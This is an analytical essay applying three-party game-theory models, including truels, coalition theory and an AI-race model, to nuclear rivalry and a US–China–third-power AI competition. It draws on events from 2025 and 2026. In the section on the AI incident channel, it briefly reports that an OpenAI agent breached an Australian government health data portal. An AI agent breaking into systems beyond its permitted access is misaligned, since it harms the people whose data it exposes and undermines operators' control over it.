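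In a three-state system, a threatened state can give resources to one of its enemies until that enemy has exactly half of the total. If A, B and C have the same strengths of 110, 100 and 90, and A and B threaten C, then C can give A 40 units, leaving A with 150, B with 100 and C with 50.

C is now safe because B can no longer safely help A attack it. If A took anything from C, A would have more than half the total and would attack B next. B cannot safely attack C alone either, because A could use the fight to get past 150. If A attacks, B and C can hold it off with their combined 150 units.

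The cheapest state to pay is the one closest to half.

| Threatened state | Payment | A afterwards | B afterwards | C afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 to B | 60 | 150 | 90 |
| B | 40 to A | 150 | 60 | 90 |
| C | 40 to A | 150 | 100 | 50 |

C never receives a payment, because it would need 60 units to reach half the total. It still has a reason to join a threat, since it keeps 90 units as an unpaid partner but only 50 as the target. A gains 40 units with either partner, while B gains only if it joins C against A. Caplow's theory gives the same preferences for strengths of 4, 3 and 2, although it assumes that players want control, and here they want resources and survival.

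Wagner accepts that the victim can end up with more by giving up resources than by fighting, but only if the transfer is complete before the third state can respond. If the third state, B, sees that the victim, C, is about to transfer resources to A, B can offer to help C resist instead. Both B and C would prefer that to letting A gain from C's offer. The result therefore requires resources that can change hands quickly, and territory with people and factories usually can't.

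It also requires accurate measurement. Suppose C believes the strengths are 110, 100 and 90 when they are really 115, 100 and 85. C's transfer of 40 units, which it meant as protection, raises A to 155 and makes A dominant. States unsure of the numbers might do better to give up too little and risk a fight.

In *Conflict and Stability in Anarchic International Systems*, Niou and Ordeshook (1990) found that a balance of power could protect every state even without outside enforcement. They claim only that this is true in at least one abstract world, which they compare to the frictionless planes of introductory physics. Van Belle tested propositions from this literature on people, in a seven-player online simulation of international politics. The simulation is a useful test of the general approach, but only an indirect test of the three-state result because it had seven players.

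### Where the disagreement with Schweller lies

Schweller and Wagner agree that two of three powers can usually defeat the third. They disagree about whether the two will stay allied long enough to do it. The answer depends on how much time and information the powers have, how they can divide the spoils, and what they want.

#### Time to act

In 1940, Germany defeated France before the Soviet Union, as the bystander, had a chance to intervene, so *r* was too high in the inequality above. France was not one of Schweller's poles, but its defeat freed Germany to turn east.

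An AI power might grow by improving its own systems rather than by conquering anyone, in which case there would be no victim to rescue. The other two would have to combine against the leader before it became stronger than both of them together. Suppose A starts with a strength of 110, B and C stay at 100 and 90, and B and C need three months to organise a response. If A grows by 10% a month, it will take nearly six months to pass their combined 190, so they will have enough time. At 50% a month it will take about six weeks, and they will be too late. Rapid growth therefore favours Schweller's view.

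#### Seeing the attack

In Wagner's model, players always know what the others have chosen, but real governments often don't. For example, the Seleucids and Macedon secretly agreed to divide Egypt's possessions. If Egypt didn't know about the agreement, it couldn't have offered either of them a better deal before they attacked.

Secrecy leaves rivals less time to respond when one power pulls ahead. If A grows by 10% a month and its rivals notice only after three months, they will have less than three months left to prepare a response that takes three. They could try to protect themselves by combining against any power that might be ahead, but this would punish countries that had done nothing. It would also make war over a false alarm more likely, which is one of the objections to sabotage as a deterrent. So secrecy reduces stability even if nobody is cheating.

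#### Dividing the spoils

Wagner's argument depends on victors being unable to commit themselves to a safe division. He thinks the political scientist William Riker went wrong in *The Theory of Political Coalitions* (1962) by using a theory in which coalition agreements are enforceable.

Here speed and secrecy may protect the third power. If a small advantage could grow quickly, each ally would have more to fear from getting slightly less than half of what they took. If each could hide what it had taken, neither could check that the division was fair. But two governments that seized an AI model could each keep a copy, and might not quarrel over it until one had more chips to run it on.

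Distrust between two powers also protects the third less if the outcome of a final fight between the two is uncertain. *Power Consolidation* (Polborn and Polborn, 2025) models three members of an authoritarian regime who share the spoils of office. Luck as well as strength decides each conflict, and two members may combine against the third even though both know they will later turn on each other.

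In a simple case, three equal players each have a third of the spoils, and any two can beat the third 80% of the time. If the pair wins, the partners fight each other with even odds, so each has a 40% chance of ending with everything. Ignoring losses from fighting, that is better on average than keeping a third. But attacking is worse for a player that mainly wants to survive, because it carries a 60% chance of losing everything.

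#### What the powers want

Wagner finds that conflicts of interest promote stability, because greedy allies cannot trust each other, so his result does not require states to have modest aims. It does require that no state will gamble its survival for a larger share. Schweller's wolves take that risk, and one of his jackals might help an aggressor pass the halfway mark in return for a small reward.

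A government that had never had unlimited aims might become a wolf for a few months if it expected a quick and secret AI advantage to be permanent. The other two would find this hard to detect, because a satisfied power hiding its research for ordinary commercial reasons would look much the same from outside.

#### Other reasons a bargain might fail

Time, information and cautious aims may not keep three powers at peace if they cannot agree on how to divide what is at stake. Gallop (2016) argues that adding a third player can make war unavoidable even when everyone has complete information. Suppose three states are dividing 100 units, and any two expect to get 90 between them by fighting the third. To keep every pair from fighting, the division must give each pair at least 90. That would take 135 units, so no division satisfies every pair.

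Wagner's *Bargaining, War, and Alliances* (2004) models bargaining and war among three states. If states balance at all in this model, they do so because they see it as a way to reduce the risk from changes in military strength that arise outside the bargaining. Such balancing is less automatic than the rescue in his 1986 model. AI powers may have more reason to balance than most, since a new algorithm could change their relative strength without any attack.

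### The three-way nuclear balance

The nuclear rivalry among the United States, Russia and China is now a test of some of these ideas. In a 2022 article in *Foreign Affairs*, the American defence analyst Andrew Krepinevich compared it to the three-body problem in physics. Two bodies that attract each other follow predictable orbits, but adding a third usually makes long-term motion impossible to predict. During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union could both accept roughly equal arsenals. With three large nuclear powers, no country can have an arsenal equal to each rival's and also to both rivals' combined.

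At most one of three nuclear-armed powers can have as many warheads as the other two combined. If A has at least as many as B and C together, and B has at least as many as A and C together, adding the two conditions shows that C has none. If the United States, Russia and China each had 1,550 warheads and the United States built up to 3,100 to match the other two, Russia would need 4,650 to do the same, and China would then need 7,750.

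The problem is still mostly in the future. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimated that in January 2025 Russia had about 4,300 warheads in its military stockpile, the United States 3,700 and China 600. Russia had about half the total, the share at which the transfer model settles. We shouldn't read much into this, because many of the Russian warheads are for short-range weapons that could not reach the United States. The Pentagon expects China to have more than 1,000 warheads by 2030. If the other two stockpiles stayed the same, Russia would have less than half the total, and no country could match its two rivals combined.

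#### Whether the totals matter

Krepinevich's critics accept his arithmetic but doubt that it matters. In another 2023 *Foreign Affairs* article, Charles Glaser, James Acton and Steve Fetter argued that the existing American arsenal could deter both rivals. A country needs enough weapons to retaliate after the worst attack it might suffer, and that number doesn't rise in proportion to the number its enemies have.

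Suppose a country has 1,500 warheads, of which 900 are at known sites on land and 600 are on submarines that nobody can find. An attacker uses two warheads to destroy each one on land. A single rival with 1,500 warheads could destroy 750, leaving the victim with 750. Two such rivals could destroy all 900 on land, leaving the 600 on submarines. The second rival reduces the surviving force by only 150 warheads, and a third would not reduce it further.

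This is persuasive if the purpose of the weapons is to retaliate against cities or industry. But American plans also call for attacking an enemy's nuclear forces to limit the damage it can do, so every new enemy missile adds a target. In 2021, researchers using satellite images found China building about 300 missile silos. Aiming two warheads at each silo would take 600 warheads, more than a third of the number the last US–Russian treaty let the United States deploy. In 2023, a bipartisan commission set up by Congress concluded that American nuclear forces had to account for combined aggression by Russia and China.

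The critics' reply is also stronger for some countries than for others. American submarines are hard to find, but China has traditionally relied more on land-based missiles and has had a much smaller force. It therefore has more reason than the United States to worry about how much of its force would survive an attack. That worry could explain some of its build-up, even if it has no plan to match its rivals. Better sensors could eventually make every country's submarines and mobile missiles more vulnerable.

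The nuclear debate therefore bears on an assumption that Wagner and Schweller share, that two countries' strengths can be added together. If enough of a country's weapons will survive any attack, its rivals gain little by combining, and it doesn't need a bystander to rescue it. If its weapons are vulnerable, its rivals' combined strength matters again, and so does how quickly one rival might break with the other.

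#### After New START

New START was the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear forces. It came into force in 2011 and allowed each country 1,550 deployed strategic warheads, as counted under the treaty's rules. The two governments extended it in 2021, which the treaty allowed only once. Russia suspended its participation in February 2023 but said it would keep to the numerical limits. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026 without a successor.

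In September 2025 Vladimir Putin had offered to observe the limits for another year if the United States did the same. Such a promise can slow a build-up, but it doesn't restore inspections, which stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. As a result, the two countries already knew less about each other's forces well before the treaty ended. Satellites can still count silos and submarines, but they are much less useful for counting the warheads inside a missile, and either country could add warheads from storage fairly quickly.

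Donald Trump has said he wants China to join nuclear arms talks. China has refused while its arsenal is so much smaller than those of the United States and Russia. An equal limit of 1,550 warheads for all three would let China expand greatly, while limiting China to about its present arsenal would make permanent the inequality it objects to. No treaty could give both the United States and Russia as many weapons as their two rivals combined, so a three-way agreement would need another goal, such as protecting each country's ability to retaliate.

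## Running a US–China–third-power rivalry through each model

This section uses three sets of assumed strengths for the United States, China and a third party: 10–7–1, 10–7–6 and 10–10–10. The first is probably closest to the present, since the 2025 counts of notable models from the United States, China and South Korea are in a ratio of about 10–6–1. A third party with a strength of 6 would have to be a very successful coalition of middle powers. The equal case is mainly useful for comparison.

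The truel needs accuracies rather than amounts of strength, so we have to assume that a power with twice the strength is twice as likely to disable its target, which may well be false. It doesn't matter whether ten points stand for an accuracy of 100% or 1%, because when the players shoot in random order, the results depend only on the ratios between their accuracies.

Using the triangle model requires specifying who is friendly with whom. The table assumes that Washington and Beijing are hostile and that the third party is on good terms with both.

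| Model | 10–7–1 | 10–7–6 | 10–10–10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truel in random order: chances of the US, China and the third | 0.505, 0.389, 0.106 | 0.272, 0.304, 0.424 | One third each |
| Coalitions | None pays | China and the third combine | Any pair may form |
| Simmel's roles | The third can mediate, or gain by luck | Both leaders court the third; the US has reason to divide the other two | Whoever stays out of a quarrel gains |
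| Dittmer's triangle | Probably no triangle | The third is the pivot | The third is the pivot, but any of the three could be |
| Schweller | Two poles | Three poles, with the US the likely victim | Three poles, and any friendship is a threat |
| Wagner | The US can defeat the other two together | All three survive, by a narrow margin | All three survive, by a wide margin |

### Duels and coalitions

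With strengths of 10, 7 and 1, the United States and China aim at each other, so the third power always reaches the final duel. There it has a 1-in-11 chance of beating the United States or a 1-in-8 chance of beating China. Its overall chance of winning is 10.6%, which is almost double its 5.6% share of the total strength but still the lowest of the three.

At 10–7–6, the third power would win the final duel 37.5% of the time against the United States and 46% against China, which is enough to make it the favourite to win the truel. The United States is the first to fall in 57% of these truels because both opponents aim at it.

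At 10–10–10, no player has a reason to prefer one target over the other, and their chances of winning are equal only if all three spread their fire evenly. If China and the third power both aim at the United States while it aims at China, the United States wins one time in six, China one in three and the third power one in two. A mild grudge could therefore affect the outcome more among equals than a large difference in strength does in other cases.

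Coalition theory gives a similar pattern for different reasons. At 10–7–1, China and the third power have only eight points together, so they can't beat the United States, which doesn't need either of them. At 10–7–6, they have thirteen. By Gamson's rule, the third power would get 46% of the prize with China and 37.5% with the United States, while China would get 54% with the third power and 41% with the United States. Each therefore prefers the other as a partner, although winning would leave the third power alone with a slightly stronger China. At 10–10–10, every pair offers its members the same half share, so the choice of partner depends on factors outside the theory, such as ideology or who makes the first offer.

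### Roles and relations

Simmel's third party can demand concessions only if its support would change who is ahead. At 10–7–1 it wouldn't, because China and the third party together would have eight points against the United States' ten. The third party may still gain by luck, for instance from China's open models, or it may host talks. At 10–7–6, its support decides who is ahead, so both leaders should compete for it. The United States also has good reason to act as a divider, since the other two are dangerous to it only together. Among three equals, each player can take any of the roles, depending on which pair is quarrelling.

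Dittmer's stricter test for a triangle is whether the balance would shift critically if a state changed sides. At 10–7–1, a defection by the third power from Washington to Beijing would turn 11–7 into 10–8, which is hardly critical unless that power also controls an essential component. At 10–7–6, the same defection would turn Washington's 16–7 lead into a 10–13 deficit.

A pivot may eventually have to choose a partner, and two cells of the table conflict on which one. In the version of Pao's formula that weights friendships by the friend's power, a third power scores 11.5 points if it sides with the United States against China and 5.5 if it sides with China. The formula therefore favors joining the stronger leader, whereas Gamson's theory predicts that the third power will join the weaker one. When power is equal, at 10–10–10, the formula gives the third power 10 points with either partner.

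### Poles and survival

Schweller's threshold for a pole is five points in the first two cases. At 10–7–1, only two powers are poles, so his argument about three doesn't apply. At 10–7–6, the two weaker poles should combine if all three powers are revisionist, and the United States would have to grow by 30% to match them. At 10–10–10, a pole facing the other two would have to double its strength.

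In Wagner's model, a state with more than half of the *total* points can eliminate the others one after another, and nobody can stop it. The United States is in that position at 10–7–1, where it has ten of the eighteen points. At 10–7–6, it would have to take another 1.5 points to reach half, which is 11.5. At 10–10–10, an attacker would have to take five. If the attacker absorbed half a point a month, the bystander would have three months to react at 10–7–6 and ten months at 10–10–10.

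Schweller and Wagner disagree most about three equal powers. Schweller thinks that distribution is the hardest for an isolated power to survive, while Wagner thinks it leaves the most time for a rescue.

### If China leads

If the United States and China trade places, their chances in the truel also swap, and the third power's stay the same. The predicted alliance also changes. At 7–10–6, Gamson's theory predicts that the United States and the third power will combine against China. Most of the likely members of a middle-power coalition already have security ties to Washington, which favor the same alliance. The present situation, 10–7–6, is a better test of the theory because its prediction there conflicts with those ties.

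Suppose the United States, China and the third power have 10, 10 and 6 points, with the United States very slightly ahead of China. Their chances are then 24%, 38% and 37.5% respectively. If China edges in front, its chances fall to 24% and those of the United States rise to 38%. A government that believed the truel described its position would therefore try to stay a close second. Both leaders say they want to be first, so either they don't believe it does or they value the lead for other reasons.

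### If the third party is a loose coalition

A coalition that can't agree will often fail to use its turn. If it acts only half the time, its effective accuracy falls from 6 to 3, and the chances become 38% for the United States, 35% for China and 27% for the coalition. To remain the favourite, it has to act on about seven turns in ten.

The effect on alliances is larger. Suppose the coalition is really six countries with one point each, and they bargain separately. The United States needs only two of them to outweigh everyone else, twelve points to eleven, while China needs five. The six points that look like a single swing vote are then much more useful to Washington than to Beijing, and no member can ask for much because Washington can turn to another.

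None of the six would be a pole, and not every member could rely on the kind of rescue Wagner describes. The United States could absorb one member and still have only eleven points, just below half the total. China and the other members might not think that member worth fighting over, but they would have to intervene to save a second.

### If a shot only wounds

Most ways of attacking an AI programme would delay it rather than end it. We can model this by supposing that a player drops out only after two hits, and that the first hit doesn't affect its accuracy. We can solve this version by working backward from the final duels, as in the ordinary truel.

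| Hits needed to remove a player, at 10–7–6 | US wins | China wins | Third wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 27.2% | 30.4% | 42.4% |
| Two | 43.7% | 23.9% | 32.4% |

The third power, the weakest player, is no longer the favourite, because China now shoots first at it instead of at the United States. If China wounds the United States first, both of the others aim at China. If China wounds the third power first, the United States tries to finish it off, and only the third power aims at China. Shooting first at the weakest player would be a mistake for China if one hit were enough to eliminate a player.

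At 10–7–1, the change makes little difference. The United States has a 54% chance, China 34% and the third power 12%. The wounding version is closer to what embargoes and sabotage can do, so I trust the famous result about the weakest player less for AI than for almost any other application.

### The danger zone

If the United States and China let a third power grow from a strength of 1 to 6, it goes from the least likely winner to the most likely. Without a third power, the United States would win a duel with China 59% of the time and China would win 41%. Both have lower chances with a third power present, and those chances fall further as it grows, so both have reason to stop it from growing.

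In the standard truel, the United States still aims at China, but that model assumes it is equally accurate against both rivals. A third power that runs on American chips is much easier to disable than China is. If its strength is *c*, and it is *k* times as easy for the United States to hit as China, the United States should aim at it first when

*k* > (119 − *c*²) / (10*c*).

The last column of the table gives this threshold. The other columns assume that *k* is 1.

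| Strength of the third power | US wins | China wins | Third wins | US should aim at it first if it is easier to hit than China by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.5% | 38.9% | 10.6% | 11.8 |
| 2 | 43.9% | 36.8% | 19.3% | 5.8 |
| 3 | 38.5% | 35.0% | 26.5% | 3.7 |
| 4 | 34.0% | 33.3% | 32.7% | 2.6 |
| 5 | 30.3% | 31.8% | 37.9% | 1.9 |
| 6 | 27.2% | 30.4% | 42.4% | 1.4 |

A tiny power is hardly worth attacking, even if it is defenceless. As it grows, it has to become less dependent on others just to stay as safe as it was. A coalition that triples its computing power by buying American processors could therefore end up in more danger.

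China also can't rescue the third power while that power's strength is below 3, because the two together are weaker than the United States. The third power becomes the favourite at a strength a little above 4 and a pole at 5. If it starts at 1 and grows 40% a year relative to the other two, it needs just over three years to reach 3 and almost five to reach 5.

China was in a position like this in 1963 and 1964, when American officials considered attacking its nuclear programme. An AI power is more likely to face pressure than a military attack. Brookings expects an independent middle-power effort to provoke Washington, which could attach conditions to chip licences, tighten the terms of cloud contracts, use security relationships to discourage members from taking part, or invoke tariff powers over semiconductors.

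Absorption may be the greater danger. According to Brookings, Reuters reported in August 2026 on a draft State Department letter saying that countries could not combine Pax Silica with "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". The letter doesn't name China, so a middle-power computing project might count as duplicative too. Reuters could not establish whether the department would send the letter.

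A rising power can reduce the risk by first becoming harder to cut off and only then becoming visibly strong. Stockpiled chips, software that can move between suppliers, and downloaded open models all lower *k* without adding much to *c*. Building a flagship data centre first and developing alternatives later is more attractive politically but leaves the country exposed for longer.

### The US–China AI dialogue

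On 25 September 2026, at the end of Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, the US and Chinese governments said they would hold talks on the risks and benefits of AI and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both announcements. The White House called the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using Donald Trump's preferred name for AI, while China called them the "AI Dialogue". Both promised another exchange by the end of November.

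Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent gave more detail about the plans in a November speech, saying he expected the two countries to compare methods of testing advanced models before release, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report by the Russian state news agency Sputnik. There seem to be no public reports that the exchange promised for November took place as a separate session.

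Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterward they had agreed that humans should always be involved in major military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks mentions this. Trump and Xi were due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

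The two countries were also still competing. On 16 November the US Commerce Department tightened its controls to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips in other countries' data centres. The rule took effect on the day of the Shenzhen meeting, and China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* says that the Chinese account of the meeting nevertheless included a promise of more cooperation on AI.

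The dialogue fits Pao's scores, which reward enemies for making peace, better than it fits the truel. But the November chip rule points away from peace, so "peace" is probably too strong a word. The leaders may only have found a danger they share, and none of the models in the table includes shared dangers.

In a truel, the third power would be nervous about any agreement between the two strongest, since a binding pact against it would be disastrous. The September agreement doesn't commit either government to act against anyone, and the incident channel doesn't have agreed rules yet. Paul Triolo, a technology consultant, told VOA that each government would first need to make its own companies report serious incidents, and that the two would then have to agree on a threshold for warning each other. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* also quotes Chris McGuire, a former US National Security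 Council official, who thinks the September results may be close to the most the relationship can support. He thinks China is close enough to the United States to believe it can catch up.

The channel could still affect third countries by leaving them out. VOA reports that Australia said an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal there. Triolo expects that an AI agent breaking into systems in the United States or China would be a likely trigger for a warning. An Australian hospital wouldn't be covered unless one of those two countries chose to pass the warning on.

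### Which way the middle powers have leaned

On 15 November, nine countries joined the United States in signing the San Francisco Declaration, which treats protecting AI supply chains as a shared task. The Tribune's *India, US, 8 other nations sign pact to safeguard AI supply chains* lists them as Japan, South Korea, India, Singapore, Australia, Israel, Qatar, the United Arab Emirates and Britain. All nine already belonged to Pax Silica. *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026), in the Chinese state newspaper Science and Technology Daily, called the group an "exclusive small circle".

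By then Pax Silica had 26 signatories and China's rival organisation had grown from 29 members to 37, most of them in the Global South. The richer middle powers have mostly sided with the United States. The strength-weighted formula predicts this, while Gamson's theory predicts the opposite at 10–7–6. But this isn't strong evidence against Gamson, because his theory makes no prediction if the real distribution is closer to 10–7–1, and several of these countries were American allies long before anyone built a large AI model.

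In Caplow's model, the strongest power has no use for a partner when strengths are 10–7–1, yet Washington has put a lot of effort into recruiting partners. The likely reason is that strength in AI isn't a single quantity. Brookings points out that American companies depend on European lithography machines and on memory and materials from Asia, so an ally with a strength of 1 may supply a part that the strongest power can't do without.

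The same countries have kept talking to Beijing. *Handshakes and the 'Silicon Curtain'*, an editorial in the Hong Kong newspaper The Standard, reports that within days of signing the declaration, Australia agreed to a dialogue with China on AI safety, and Singapore's prime minister discussed cooperation in healthcare and manufacturing. Kazakhstan belongs to both groups. These countries are behaving like Simmel's third party when both sides want its support, although they seem to be getting access and goodwill rather than large concessions.

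The November chip rule complicates the idea that Washington rewards its friends. *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*, on the news aggregator Head Topics, reports that the rule requires licences for shipments to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, with an exemption for companies based in the United States. Singapore had signed the San Francisco Declaration the day before, while Malaysia, Indonesia and Brazil belong to the Chinese-led organisation. The rule seems to apply where Chinese customers can rent data centres, regardless of the host country's loyalty, so a measure aimed at China also hurts these countries.

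Russia is a different kind of third power. Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin held their first three-way summit in Shenzhen and issued a joint "Declaration Toward Peace". Analysts in Head Topics' *Xi gains strategic space as Trump touts pomp of third summit* described the declaration as vague. China had the best position at the meeting because it was the host and was on good terms with both guests. But Washington and Moscow were also speaking directly to each other, so it is too early to call China the pivot.

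| Event | Model it favours | What would count against that reading |
|---|---|---|
| AI dialogue and incident channel | Pao's scores, in which hostile pairs make peace | The talks lapse, or the channel never opens |
| Chip rule of 16 November | The truel, in which the leaders target each other | Washington eases controls on China while tightening them on middle powers |
| San Francisco Declaration | The strength-weighted triangle, in which a third party joins the stronger side | Signatories refuse when membership becomes costly |
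| Australia, Singapore and Kazakhstan keep ties to both leaders | Simmel's courted third party | One leader demands exclusivity and they accept |
| Draft letter against joining rival initiatives | Structural balance, in which a pivot has to choose | The State Department never sends it, or members ignore it |

Three months of events are weak evidence for choosing between the models, and an analyst could fit most of them to a different row. The last two rows are the most useful because their predictions are incompatible. If Kazakhstan is still in both groups at the end of 2027 and has not been penalized, structural balance will look wrong for this triangle.

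### Whether it is a race instead

A critic could reject the truel calculations altogether on the grounds that AI powers win by finishing first, not by removing one another. In the best-known model of such a race, published by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman in 2016, nobody fires at anybody. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) restates it for any number of competitors. Each has a capability, *c*, and chooses a level of safety, *s*, between 0 and 1, which is its chance of avoiding a disaster. Precautions take time, so a competitor's score is

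*c* − *s*

and the highest score wins. If the winner's system causes a disaster, everyone gets zero.

In all three cases, ten points of strength equal a capability of 1, everyone knows everyone's capability, and losing is as bad as a disaster. At 10–7–1, China loses nothing by abandoning all precautions, which gives it a score of 0.7. The United States must score just above that to stay ahead, so its safety level can be only about 0.3, and the chance of disaster is 70%.

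At 10–7–6, the chance of disaster is still 70%. The third power can score at most 0.6, too little to threaten the leader, so raising it from 1 to 6, which made it the favourite in the truel, has no effect on the race. At 10–10–10, anyone who takes precautions falls behind, so nobody takes any and disaster is certain. A different scale would change the percentages (if ten points equalled a capability of 2, the first two cases would be 40%) but not the order of the cases.

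A third competitor does raise the risk when nobody knows in advance how strong it will be. If each competitor's capability is a random number between 0 and 1, the average gap between the top two shrinks from 1/3 with two competitors to 1/4 with three, and the average chance of disaster rises from 67% to 75%.

The third power's strength also matters if the leaders sabotage each other. Suppose the United States sets China back from 7 to 5. If the third power's strength is 1, the US lead widens to five points and the risk drops to 50%. If the third power's strength is 6, it becomes the runner-up and the risk drops only to 60%. A Chinese attack that set the United States back from 10 to 8 would raise the risk to 90%. In a truel, the third power benefits when the leaders attack each other, but here it may share in any disaster that follows.

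The race might be even harder to slow than this suggests. In the model from *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), fear of coming second removes the value of waiting, and players deploy their systems as if there were no risk of catastrophe, however large the catastrophe would be. *Against racing to AGI* disputes the assumptions behind such results, arguing that people overestimate the prize and that racing makes opponents more likely to race, so a government that raced could be acting against its own interest. I find this convincing for a leader with a comfortable margin, but less so for one that believes its rival is weeks behind.

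In the truel, a weak third power should let the leaders fight, but in the race it should want both to slow down, because at 10–7–1 it has no realistic chance of the prize and still bears a full share of the risk. Canada seems to be taking the second approach. Clubic's *Pour peser davantage dans l'IA face aux États-Unis, l'Europe ouvre ses supercalculateurs* reports that Ottawa has proposed an international council to supervise frontier models, modelled on the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators. But Canada has also joined Europe's shared supercomputing programme, which makes more sense for a country that wants to stay in the contest, so its policy isn't a clean test of the two models.

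The objection is strongest against the truel. The governments' public moves between September and November were licences, declarations and meetings, none of which was an attempt to eliminate a rival, and the governments talked constantly about who was ahead. The objection is weaker against coalition theory and the triangle, because competitors in a race still need suppliers and can still agree to slow down.

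The racing model also makes a weak assumption that the race has a finish. If being first to some level of AI brings a permanent advantage, only the gap between the leaders matters, and a third power with a strength of 6 has no influence on the outcome. If the leader can lose its position a year later, as AI companies often have, there is no single winner, and the third power's choice of partner still matters.
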